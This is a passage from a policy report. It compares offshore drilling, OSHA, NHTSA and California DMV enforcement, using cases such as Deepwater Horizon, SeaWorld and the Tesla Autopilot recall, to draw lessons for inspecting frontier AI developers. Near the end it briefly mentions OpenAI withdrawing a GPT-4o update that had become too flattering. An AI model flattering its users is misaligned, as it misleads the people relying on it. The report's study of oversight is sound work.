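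Inspections also seem to have become more frequent. MMS made 4,892 in 2009, or about one and a half per facility. In 2025 the safety bureau made about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures. There were fewer than 1,300 structures by then, so this was about nine inspections each. The two agencies may have counted inspections or structures differently, so the true increase could be smaller.

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order reversing the split by merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that they duplicated each other's management and computer systems, and that reviews of the disaster blamed mainly the companies' operational failures, not the structure of MMS. The commission did blame the companies for the immediate causes, but it also wrote that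 combining leasing and safety had led to "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and made the agency more open to outside pressure.

The order leaves revenue collection in its separate office, which avoids one source of conflict. But the inspector general's evidence of pressure on staff was mostly about leasing, and the order puts leasing and safety back under one director. Cruickshank thinks a combined agency could still give safety priority if its leaders want that. The order keeps the safety rules adopted since 2010 and requires the new director to expand the inspection programme.

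However, the two bureaus' full-time staff fell from 1,500 under the Biden administration to about 1,000 in April 2026, and the Trump administration proposed cutting it to 874. The bureau's top safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels". The administration put him on leave after the comment made news. Democrats in Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to examine whether the merger removes the "firewall" between leasing and safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office.

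Officials also still leave the regulator for the industry. *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, would leave the following month for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well. James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for the energy industry, says the industry did not push for the merger.

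Interior Secretaries split the US offshore regulator and later reversed the split by order, without an Act of Congress. A legislature that wants an AI inspectorate to stay independent would do better to write the separation into statute.

### What government lawyers obtained from BP

After the blowout, the US Justice Department won penalties against BP far heavier than any MMS had imposed. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, 11 of them over the deaths, to pay $4bn, and to accept outside monitors of its safety and ethics for four years. In September 2014 a federal judge, Carl Barbier, found that BP had been grossly negligent, which greatly increased the maximum penalty for the pollution.

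BP then settled with the federal government and the five Gulf states of Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, whose attorneys general had pursued the states' claims. Barbier approved the consent order in April 2016, almost six years after the blowout. The settlement was worth up to $20.8bn, including a civil penalty of $5.5bn, about $8bn for damage to natural resources and $4.9bn for the states' economic losses. The civil penalty was about 6,000 times the total MMS had collected in civil penalties from the whole industry in 2009.

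The lawsuits also established who was at fault, using evidence that each side could challenge in public. The lawyers who brought them had no lease sales to protect, although attorneys general face other pressures, including from donors.

But the Gulf states' lawyers acted only after the harm. Before 20 April 2010 they had no spill to sue over and no reason to know that a crew would misread a pressure test. The settlement compensated the states for lost income, but its terms bound only BP, while about 130 companies held leases in the Gulf. New rules for all of them, on well control, blowout preventers and safety management, had to come from the Interior Department.

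### Capture risks in AI oversight

Expertise on frontier models is even scarcer than expertise on deepwater wells. MMS struggled to hire engineers because oil companies paid more, and New York's new AI office will face the same competition from AI developers. Officials who cannot test a model themselves would have to ask its developer to explain the test results, much as some MMS inspectors asked platform staff to explain the equipment.

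Governments have so far solved part of this problem by hiring from AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart in 2024. These hires are not evidence of leniency, and they gave governments skills that would have taken too long to develop through training. The greater risk comes from officials moving to industry, since a tester may later want a job at the company whose model they are testing.

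After the gifts scandal, MMS promised controls such as a two-year waiting period to limit conflicts of interest, and the inspector general recommended that inspectors disclose each year any past jobs and personal ties in the industry. An AI inspectorate could easily adopt both measures. Disclosure would be a small burden, but a waiting period would be harder on the inspectorate because it would rule out many of the few people who can do the work.

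Research on capture in AI policy still mostly covers what experts expect. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, as a channel for industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. The interviews suggest where to look for capture, but they do not measure how far companies have changed any regulator's decisions.

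The AI Security Institute needs developers' permission to test their models, a weakness that even MMS did not have, because MMS inspectors never needed BP's consent to board a rig. If the institute published a harsh assessment, the developer could refuse to let it test the next model. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing access to one would greatly reduce what the institute can examine. Testers who know this may soften their findings without being asked. A legal right of access, like the one section 20 of the 1974 Act gives British safety inspectors, would remove that leverage.

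## American workplace inspections: OSHA citations and the right to contest them

MMS's offshore inspectors could shut down a platform, though they rarely did. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Labor Department agency that enforces workplace safety law, have no such power. They can accuse an employer of breaking the law and propose a penalty. If the employer objects, an independent commission decides the case. Only a federal judge can order dangerous work to stop at once.

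### From the inspection to the appeals court

On 24 February 2010, a killer whale called Tilikum pulled trainer Dawn Brancheau into the pool during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando, Florida, and she drowned. According to the federal appeals court's judgment in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (D.C. Circuit, 2014), an OSHA officer investigated and the Labor Department issued three citations.

A citation is a written accusation that describes the breach, sets a date for correcting it and usually comes with a proposed penalty. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, OSHA has six months from a violation to issue a citation, and the employer has 15 working days to contest it. If the employer doesn't contest it in that time, the citation becomes a final order.

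SeaWorld contested the second citation, which alleged that the company had willfully exposed trainers to drowning and injury by letting them work close to killer whales without protection. OSHA proposed a $70,000 penalty and suggested physical barriers between trainers and whales, or other equally effective controls.

Contests go to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which is independent of OSHA and the Labor Department. An administrative law judge at the commission hears the evidence first. According to *New Challenges Loom for OSHA and OSHRC Amid Quorum Issues*, a note by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the judge's decision becomes final within 30 days unless a commissioner selects the case for review. The employer can then go to a federal appeals court.

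In 2012 the judge found that SeaWorld had broken the law but not willfully, and cut the penalty to $7,000. OSHA had no specific standard for work with killer whales and had not shown that SeaWorld knew its conduct was illegal or was indifferent to its trainers' safety. The commission declined to review the decision. In April 2014, more than four years after Brancheau's death, the D.C. Circuit upheld it 2–1.

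The cut in the penalty points to a weakness of general duties. It is hard to prove that a company knowingly broke the law when no rule specified what the law required. An AI enforcer relying only on a general duty would probably have the same trouble winning heavy penalties in its first cases.

### The duty to correct during a contest

While a contest is pending, the company need not pay the fine or make the safety changes, as Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) reports. Under section 10 of the 1970 Act, the time allowed for correcting the hazard starts only when the commission issues its final order, provided that the employer is contesting in good faith and not just to cause delay or avoid a penalty. Most employers with an arguable defence can probably meet this condition.

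SeaWorld made some changes anyway. After Brancheau's death it stopped trainers from swimming with its killer whales, and kept trainers behind a barrier or at a distance from Tilikum. A less cautious employer could have carried on as before until the judge's decision became final in 2012. Even then the judge gave SeaWorld six more months to comply, because it had trouble scheduling two expert consultants.

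British companies can also suspend an improvement notice by appealing, but an HSE inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can serve a prohibition notice instead. An OSHA inspector has to start a longer process under Section 13 of the Act, which covers dangers that could be expected to kill or seriously harm someone before the ordinary procedure could remove them. The inspector must warn the employer and the workers, and recommend that the Labor Department ask a federal district court for an order. In an urgent case the judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the employer, but it lasts no more than five days.

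Many employers will stop work when an inspector tells them that someone could die, but OSHA needs a court order to compel those who refuse. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from an inspector's mistake, like the one about Chevron's corroded stairs, but people may remain in danger while government lawyers prepare the application. Since the Supreme Court's decision in Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), OSHA has also generally needed a warrant to inspect a workplace when the employer refuses entry.

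### Penalties in 2026

*2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026), a memorandum to OSHA's regional administrators, lists maximum penalties of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one. An employer that fails to correct a violation by the deadline can owe another $16,550 a day, generally for up to 30 days, or about $500,000 in total. The maximums are the same as in 2025 because the law ties the annual increase to the October inflation figure, which a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing.

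OSHA bases the penalty for a serious violation on how likely an injury is and how severe it could be. The starting figure ranges from $7,093 to the maximum, and OSHA then applies reductions. Since July 2025, employers with up to 25 workers have been eligible for a 70% reduction based on their size, which was previously limited to those with ten or fewer. Some states, including California, run their own workplace inspectorates under plans approved by OSHA. OSHA says these states must set maximum penalties at least as effective as the federal ones.

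These penalties would be small for a frontier developer. The maximum for a willful violation is about a sixth of the $1m that California can seek under SB 53, and about 0.03% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500m. The order to correct the hazard would matter far more, but contesting the citation suspends that order.

### A commission without enough members

The review commission has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. By March 2025 it had gone nearly two years with fewer than two members, and nearly three dozen cases were waiting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025). Its only remaining commissioner left the following month. The Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare as a commissioner on 7 October 2025, but he cannot issue decisions alone, according to National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed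 to OSHRC* (2025).

The commission apparently still lacked a quorum in May 2026. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for May 2026* (2026) shows 36 cases pending at both the start and end of the month, with none added or removed.

Administrative law judges can still hear new contests, and a party that loses can go to an appeals court if no commissioner has selected the case for review. But cases already before the commissioners cannot move forward, and an employer in one of them may be able to leave an alleged hazard in place until the president nominates and the Senate confirms a second member.

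The judges' position is also less secure than it was. Ogletree Deakins sees openings for employers to challenge their authority.

So politicians can weaken an inspectorate by leaving seats empty on the body that hears appeals, even if the inspectorate keeps all its staff and powers. A legislature that set up an AI inspectorate could reduce this risk by keeping orders in force during an appeal unless a judge suspended them.

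### The four things OSHA must prove

OSHA brought the SeaWorld case under the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the 1970 Act. The clause requires employers to keep their workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring employees, or are likely to. OSHA uses it where no specific standard covers the danger. To establish a violation, it must prove that:

1. an activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
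2. the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
3. the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did cause it; and
4. a feasible means existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

On the fourth point, OSHA has to show that a reasonably prudent employer who knew the industry would have taken the precaution named in the citation. If the employer already has a safety programme, OSHA must also show that the programme is inadequate. In a British prosecution, the company bears the burden of proof on this point. The American clause is also narrower than the British duties because it protects only employees, so a developer would not breach it if its model harmed members of the public but none of its staff.

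OSHA lost two earlier cases that the D.C. Circuit discussed. In one, it wanted the Postal Service to give letter carriers better reflective clothing for work in the dark. It lost because it could not show that cars had hit carriers who were hard to see in their existing clothing, or that the new clothing would have helped.

In the other, from 1986, OSHA accused Pelron, a chemical manufacturer, of allowing the possibility that ethylene oxide would build up in its plant. The commission rejected this because nobody could prevent the mere possibility of a buildup. An AI enforcer that defined the hazard as "the model might misbehave" would make the same mistake as OSHA. It would do better to name something the developer controls, such as running the model with unmonitored access to the internet.

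### The evidence against SeaWorld

SeaWorld disputed the second and fourth elements. It said close contact with killer whales was not a recognised hazard, because the company rewarded the whales for good behaviour and taught trainers to spot signs of aggression. OSHA's best evidence against this came from the company's own files. SeaWorld's incident reports described whales that attacked without warning or did not respond to emergency procedures. Its managers had repeatedly urged caution. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and SeaWorld already banned its staff from swimming with him.

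The fourth element was easier to prove because SeaWorld had adopted barriers and minimum distances for Tilikum after the death. SeaWorld never argued that it couldn't do the same for its other whales.

OSHA had less technical expertise than SeaWorld. OSHA's expert had spent thousands of hours watching killer whales in the wild but had never studied captive ones or trained any. SeaWorld's expert was one of its former trainers. The judge let OSHA's expert testify but considered his limited experience when weighing his testimony, and the appeals court accepted this.

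An AI enforcer could win in much the same way, using outside experts who know less than the company and internal records that show what the company knew. But relying on those records gives companies a reason to keep fewer of them. SeaWorld's own records of near misses helped prove the case against it. A law that relied on such evidence would need to require developers to record near misses.

The case also raises the question of consistency between state and federal inspectors. After investigating an earlier attack at SeaWorld's San Diego park, in which a whale dragged a trainer underwater and broke a bone in his foot, California's inspectorate issued no citation. In a February 2007 memorandum, it praised the company's training but warned that nobody could guarantee trainers' safety in the water with the whales. Both decisions may have been defensible, since the federal case involved a different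 park and a death. SeaWorld argued that California's decision had left it without fair notice of what the law required. The court replied that the state's decision did not settle the federal question, and that the memorandum had contained a warning.

### Brett Kavanaugh's dissent

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, thought the Labor Department had no authority to decide how much danger to allow in a whale show. He relied on the Pelron decision, which he read as protecting an industry's normal activities, such as tackling in football or speeding in motor racing, from the general duty clause. SeaWorld had decided that close contact with whales was part of its show, and he did not think officials could redefine the business.

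Kavanaugh accepted that OSHA may regulate dangerous trades such as logging and roofing, because there it makes the work safer without forbidding the product, the timber or the roof. In a sport or a show, he argued, the work is itself the product. He also thought the department was treating similar cases differently, since it disclaimed any power to ban tackling but could not explain why tackling was more essential to football than close contact was to SeaWorld.

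The majority answered mostly with facts. SeaWorld had already taken its trainers out of the water, and the shows had continued. SeaWorld did not claim that the changes hurt its profits or that the public came to see trainers in danger. The majority added that the trainers' acceptance of the risk made no difference, because Congress had put the duty on employers.

The majority had the better argument on SeaWorld's facts, because the company had shown that it could run its business with the precautions. Kavanaugh's objection is stronger where a precaution would remove what customers pay for. A frontier developer could raise it against an order to remove a model's ability to find security flaws, since that may be the model's purpose. His distinction helps the developer less during training, because keeping an unreleased model away from outside computers changes how the company makes its product,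 much as a harness changes how a roofer works.

### The 2025 proposal to narrow the clause

Eleven years after winning the case, OSHA proposed narrowing the general duty clause in line with the dissent. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), the clause would no longer cover hazards from inherently risky activities that are integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, if the employer could not eliminate the hazard without fundamentally altering the activity. OSHA cited Kavanaugh's dissent and later Supreme Court decisions that require clear authority from Congress before an agency settles questions of great economic or political importance.

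OSHA estimated that the change would affect only about 1,500 workers and save their employers $514,000 a year. But it left the key terms undefined and asked the public to suggest definitions. *OSHA's Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that the reasoning could extend to any work with inherent risks. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* gives emergency response as one example.

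The proposal drew 865 comments, including *EPI comment on OSHA's “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule*, in which the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, strongly opposed any limit on the clause. Seyfarth Shaw's *Report From Day 1 Of The 2026 ABA OSH Law Conference* (2026) describes a panel of lawyers who thought the change would clarify the clause without removing an employer's duty to provide a safe workplace. The lawyers still spoke of it as a proposal in March 2026, and OSHA does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

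Courts could narrow OSHA's powers even if the agency drops the proposal. The SeaWorld majority deferred to the Labor Department's reading of the Act where it was reasonable, but since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves. In July 2026 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, did so in a dispute over a $691 penalty arising from a December 2021 incident. It struck down OSHA's rule that employers must record mental illnesses caused by work, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* explains. A frontier developer with good lawyers could likewise use a small penalty to challenge the rule behind it, and would have far more reason to try than most employers.

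### Whether inspections change conduct

The best evidence that inspections prevent injuries comes from California, where the inspectorate chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong, so a simple comparison can make inspections look useless or even harmful. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

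This is strong evidence about ordinary injuries in dangerous trades. It is weaker evidence about diseases that take decades to develop, or about disasters too rare to appear in a sample of that size. The inspectors also had detailed rules to enforce and familiar hazards to look for.

Publicity may spread the effect of an inspection to companies that inspectors never visit. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares penalties just above and just below the cutoff, where the workplaces should be similar except that OSHA publicised only the penalties above it. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and those workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would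 have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

The estimate applies to penalties near the cutoff and to employers close enough to hear about them. Johnson's evidence suggests those employers worried about how their workers would react. Press releases might also have less effect if OSHA issued one for every violation.

Both effects depend on inspectors finding violations. Lawyers at the same 2026 conference discussed figures that suggest a general decline in OSHA enforcement. Mondaq's *Cutting-Edge Workplace And Occupational Safety Legal And Compliance Issues Highlighted* attributes the decline at least partly to staffing problems. Seyfarth Shaw notes that the data are disputed.

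Neither result transfers directly to frontier AI. The California study averaged over hundreds of workplaces where people get hurt every year. With only a handful of AI developers, chance differences between them would hide a 9% improvement, and the harm that matters most may never have happened at any of them. Publicity would also work differently, because the developers already watch one another closely and attract constant news coverage, so rivals would learn little from a press release. It might have more effect on a developer's own engineers, who can easily find work elsewhere, if it revealed a danger the company had kept from them.

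## American vehicle recalls: NHTSA and automated driving software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, deals with products that a company may already have sold to millions of people, whereas OSHA deals with hazards one workplace at a time. NHTSA's main tool is the recall, in which a manufacturer tells owners about a safety defect and fixes it for free. NHTSA has used recalls to change driving software, so they are a useful precedent for correcting an AI system already in use.

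### From a complaint to a recall order

In the US, a carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards. No official approves them before they go on sale, but NHTSA checks afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. These robotaxis have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit of the technical data behind Tesla's certification the same day, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

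A car can meet every standard and still have a defect. Makers must recall vehicles with any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and NHTSA includes defects "governed by software". In 1975, a federal appeals court held in a case about General Motors truck wheels that a defect can include failures caused by misuse the maker should have foreseen. The ruling matters for driver assistance, where the typical misuse is to stop watching the road.

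NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation collects complaints from vehicle owners and reports from manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, its experts review every complaint, and no fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. If they see a possible pattern, the office opens a preliminary evaluation. It can then upgrade this to an engineering analysis, in which staff gather more data and test vehicles. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of eight months for the first stage and 18 months for the second.

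If the evidence points to a defect, NHTSA asks the maker for a recall. If the maker refuses, the government must let it argue that there is no defect, or that the defect does not affect safety, before making a final decision and ordering a recall, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. The maker can contest the order in federal court. While the case is pending, the Secretary of Transportation can require the maker to send owners a provisional warning, which must mention that the maker disputes the finding, according to OpenJurist's *49 USC 30121*.

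NHTSA seldom orders a recall. The law requires manufacturers to act on defects they identify themselves, so a manufacturer can start a recall at any point in an investigation. Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled* notes that most recalls are called voluntary, although many follow an NHTSA investigation.

Both sides have reasons to avoid an order. The government risks losing in court. It sued General Motors in 1983 over the brakes on about 1.1 million cars, lost in 1987, and lost again on appeal the following year. For a maker, an order means a public dispute and a formal finding that injured people could cite in their own lawsuits. A maker that files a recall voluntarily can propose its own remedy without admitting that NHTSA is right.

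### The Autopilot investigation

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 8 June 2022.

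NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a staff review of 956 reported Tesla crashes, which used videos, data logs and the cars' event recorders where available. The staff set aside 489 crashes for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

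Staff could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. In a similar check of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

NHTSA also tested vehicles and questioned other makers about their systems. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and then switched its steering off, while the other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA staff called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver's attention. Few law offices could have reached that judgement without hiring outside engineers. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) identifies at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

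On 16 October 2023 NHTSA began discussing its tentative conclusions with Tesla. Tesla said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that it did not agree with the agency's analysis but would recall the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. It filed the report, which covered 2,031,220 vehicles, on 12 December and planned to start sending out a software update on or shortly after that day.

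The recall came 851 days after NHTSA opened its investigation. NHTSA started discussing its conclusions with Tesla 57 days before the recall, so it had spent most of the time building the case.

Crashes continued during the investigation. Between August 2022 and August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 more crashes in the three categories, four of them fatal. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The crash was fatal, and NHTSA thought an attentive driver could have avoided it.

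The delay before the recall grows to more than seven and a half years if counted from the first known death, that of a driver using Autopilot in Florida in May 2016. NHTSA closed an investigation of the system in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

The delay arose partly because NHTSA needed evidence from many crashes to tell whether Autopilot's warnings were too weak or individual drivers had been careless. An inspector, by contrast, can see at once that a lathe has no guard. An AI enforcer would face the same difficulty as NHTSA with a model that fails rarely and in varied ways.

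### Whether the update worked

The update enlarged the warnings on some cars, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and checked their attention more strictly near traffic controls off the highway. It also added a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and a one-week suspension from using it for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

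That figure measures delivery of the fix, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) rightly warns against reading it as proof that the fix worked. NHTSA had early doubts, and on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened a "recall query" to assess the remedy. By then it had found 20 crashes in updated cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

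NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sets out further concerns. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers found no difference in when the old and new software started giving warnings. Existing owners had to turn on the simpler activation method themselves, and could turn it off even while driving. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce skidding crashes, and NHTSA asked why the recall had not included them.

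The 20 crashes alone do not show that the remedy failed, because their significance depends on how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. The agency aims to finish a recall query within eight months, but more than two and a half years later it does not appear to have announced a result.

### Full Self-Driving under investigation

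In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that can obey traffic lights and change lanes but still needs an attentive driver. It is examining whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, after 17 months, more than twice its target time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's analysis found that a newer version of its detection software might have affected three of the nine. The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) planned to examine six more incidents.

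NHTSA's questions have become very detailed. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, the agency asked how far the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how long FSD takes to alert the driver once it detects a problem. It also demanded the emails, meeting notes and test records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in 2021.

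In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD running red lights and entering opposing lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla had already acted to fix the problem. In October 2026, NHTSA also began considering a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

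Some investigations end without a recall. In April 2026 NHTSA closed one into Tesla's Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a parked car remotely. It had found 159 incidents but no injuries, and decided that six software updates had dealt with the problem, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*. Closing investigations after software updates gives makers a reason to fix software quickly, but also lets them avoid the formal duties of a recall. When NHTSA closed a different investigation, into sudden braking, it said that closing a case is not a finding that no defect exists.

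Tesla argues that its software makes driving safer. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reproduces the company's figures of one serious collision for every 6.0 million miles on FSD and one for every 2.0 million in Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. The comparison covers a very large distance, but drivers choose when to use FSD and may prefer easier roads and better weather. Even if FSD is safer on average, it could still have a defect that requires a recall, just as a car with an excellent crash record would need one if its brakes failed in the cold.

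### Cruise and the power of a licence

The California Department of Motor Vehicles moved much faster against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, with immediate effect.

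The department could do this because Cruise needed its permission to put driverless cars on the road. The department said the cars were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials complained that the company had not shown them footage of the dragging at their first meeting, but Cruise insisted that it had. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but had connection problems and did not point out the dragging.

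The permits had given the department leverage before. In August 2023, a day after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

The federal process took longer. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars about five weeks after the crash, but NHTSA's consent order did not come until 30 September 2024, almost a year after the crash and eleven months after Cruise lost the use of its permits. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5m for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and to improve its reporting.

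California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted quickly because it could suspend a permit before the company could contest the decision. In July 2022 the department accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. That case went before a judge, and the department did not decide it until December 2025, when it gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension. Tesla did not need a driverless permit for either system, because both require a human driver.

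A similar licence for frontier AI would let an official stop a dangerous deployment without first proving a defect or winning a lawsuit. It would also give the official great power over a company's survival. The official might hesitate to use that power against a favoured company or use it too readily against an unpopular one. A prompt appeal to an independent tribunal would reduce the risk of overuse but would do little about the reluctance to act.

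### Crash data, specialists and political pressure

NHTSA's investigations depend on a June 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot review, 510 came from reports under the order, and four such reports prompted the FSD visibility investigation. Unlike California's SB 53, the order generally applies whether or not the system caused the injury.

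The data still have gaps. The crash reports Tesla receives automatically are mostly of crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, but airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes known to the police. Tesla did not report one fatal crash from November 2023 until June 2024. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency thought could have led to under-reporting.

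NHTSA sees crash details that the public does not. After a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, the company reported that driver assistance had been engaged but redacted details of the crash (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found details redacted in other federal records that November. Redaction may protect trade secrets, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether NHTSA is doing enough.

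The agency has few specialists for this work. According to an older NHTSA report, its defects office had more than 90 staff, but they deal with every kind of vehicle and fault. The automation safety office had about seven people when the Trump administration cut NHTSA's staff in February 2025, and it reportedly lost three of them. Many more employees left the agency later that year through voluntary departure schemes.

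Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was then the public face of the administration's cost-cutting drive, while NHTSA was investigating his company. Critics saw an obvious conflict of interest. NHTSA replied that it was still larger than before its substantial growth under the previous administration, and that it would enforce the law against every maker. In June 2025 NHTSA also relaxed the crash-reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Tesla had disliked the order, but the change helped its competitors too.

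NHTSA's actions after the cuts are evidence that it kept pursuing Tesla. It opened the traffic-violation investigation, upgraded the visibility case and audited the Cybercab. But an investigation costs a company much less than a recall, and apparently none of these actions had led to a recall by late November 2026. The cuts may have slowed the work, though NHTSA was already missing its targets before 2025. The first stage of the Autopilot case took almost ten months. Some politicians want the agency to do more. Digital Trends reports that a congressman cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers when pressing the Department of Transportation about Tesla's safeguards.

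### Recalling a model from the developer's computers

A developer that serves an AI model from its own computers could carry out a recall faster than Tesla, because it could change the model for every user at once instead of having to reach owners and wait for their cars to install an update. It could restore an earlier version, restrict a dangerous capability or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering.

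Besides this technical ability, an enforceable recall would need a law that defines what counts as a defect in a model, probably including failures under foreseeable misuse, and lets a regulator order a remedy if the developer refuses. The emergency orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act would do part of this.

The regulator would also have to check that the remedy works, since a developer might train a model to refuse one dangerous request but not the same request in different words. Testers would need access to both the old and new versions, as NHTSA's testers had for Autopilot, and the developer would have to report later changes that might undo the fix.

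Withdrawing a model could cause harm if hospitals or businesses relied on it. A regulator could instead allow an older version to keep running. It could also restrict only the dangerous function, but it would need to know whether that function could be separated from the rest of the model.

Recall works less well once copies of a model leave the developer's control. If the developer publishes the model's weights, or a thief steals them, users can keep running the faulty version on their own computers. A recall also comes too late for a model that causes a catastrophe during testing, before any customer has used it. To address that risk, an enforcer would need the power to inspect the developer's internal systems and stop work there.

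## Attorneys general, investigative demands and political targets

Before suing an AI developer, a state attorney general learns about the company mainly by sending it civil investigative demands. These are easy to issue, which helps an attorney general who suspects a hidden danger, but also one who wants to harass a political opponent. Targets of both Republican and Democratic attorneys general have gone to federal court claiming that the demands against them were politically motivated.

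### How a demand works

Texas law, as described in the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), lets the attorney general's office issue an investigative demand to anyone it believes may have documents relevant to an investigation of a possible breach of the state's consumer protection act. The office need not believe that the recipient has done anything wrong, and some recipients are only witnesses who know the industry.

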